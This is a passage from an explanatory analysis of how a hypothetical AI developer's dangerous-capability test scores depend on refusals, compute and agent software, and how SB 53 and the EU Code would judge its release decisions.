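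Real gains are harder to separate than these. AISI says it cannot precisely distinguish the effect of agent software from that of the model's own ability. Improvements can also depend on one another, because extra attempts at a task achieve nothing if the model refuses every time. An expert could test every combination of refusals (removed or kept), budget (large or small) and software (new or old). That would require eight versions of the test, but it would show which omissions kept the score below 25.

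### The rival's secret method

None of the standards clearly requires the developer to use a method it could not obtain. An American court could compare the method with George Horton's secret kill switch. Neither the 1997 European judgment nor the Code settles the point, although the accessibility condition should protect the developer in a product case. If the developer's risk scenario involved attackers who had stolen the method, the requirement to match their abilities might apply, but few scenarios would include such attackers.

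The uncertainty makes little difference in this case, because the secret method raises the score from 36 to 41, and both scores are above 25. The method could decide the outcome only for a developer that had removed the refusals but did not have to use either the extra computing time or the March software. That developer's score would rise from 21 to 26.

In July, the developer learns from the outside team's result that its model can solve 41 of the tasks, although the method is still secret. Under the Code, that is a strong reason to reassess the risk, and the developer can add safeguards without knowing how the method works. By the reasoning of the Srebrenica case, a developer that knows of a serious risk would have little excuse for waiting until it could reproduce the result.

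### What the framework promised

Whether the developer kept its own promise depends on the wording of its framework. If the framework requires stronger safeguards once a model "scores 25 in our tests", the developer kept its promise when it released a model that had scored 12. If it requires them once a model "can solve 25 tasks", the developer may have broken its promise on the day of release, and its honest belief in the score would not excuse it under SB 53. The developer would reply that whether a model "can" solve a task depends on the tools and computing time available, which the framework did not specify.

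A developer may also make the European requirements enforceable in California by writing them into its own framework. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for SB 53 and the EU Code. If the invented developer did the same and promised elicitation at the level the Code requires, California's Attorney General could treat a failure to remove refusals as a breach of that promise. If the developer instead wrote a separate, vaguer framework for California, it could leave the refusals in without breaching that framework.
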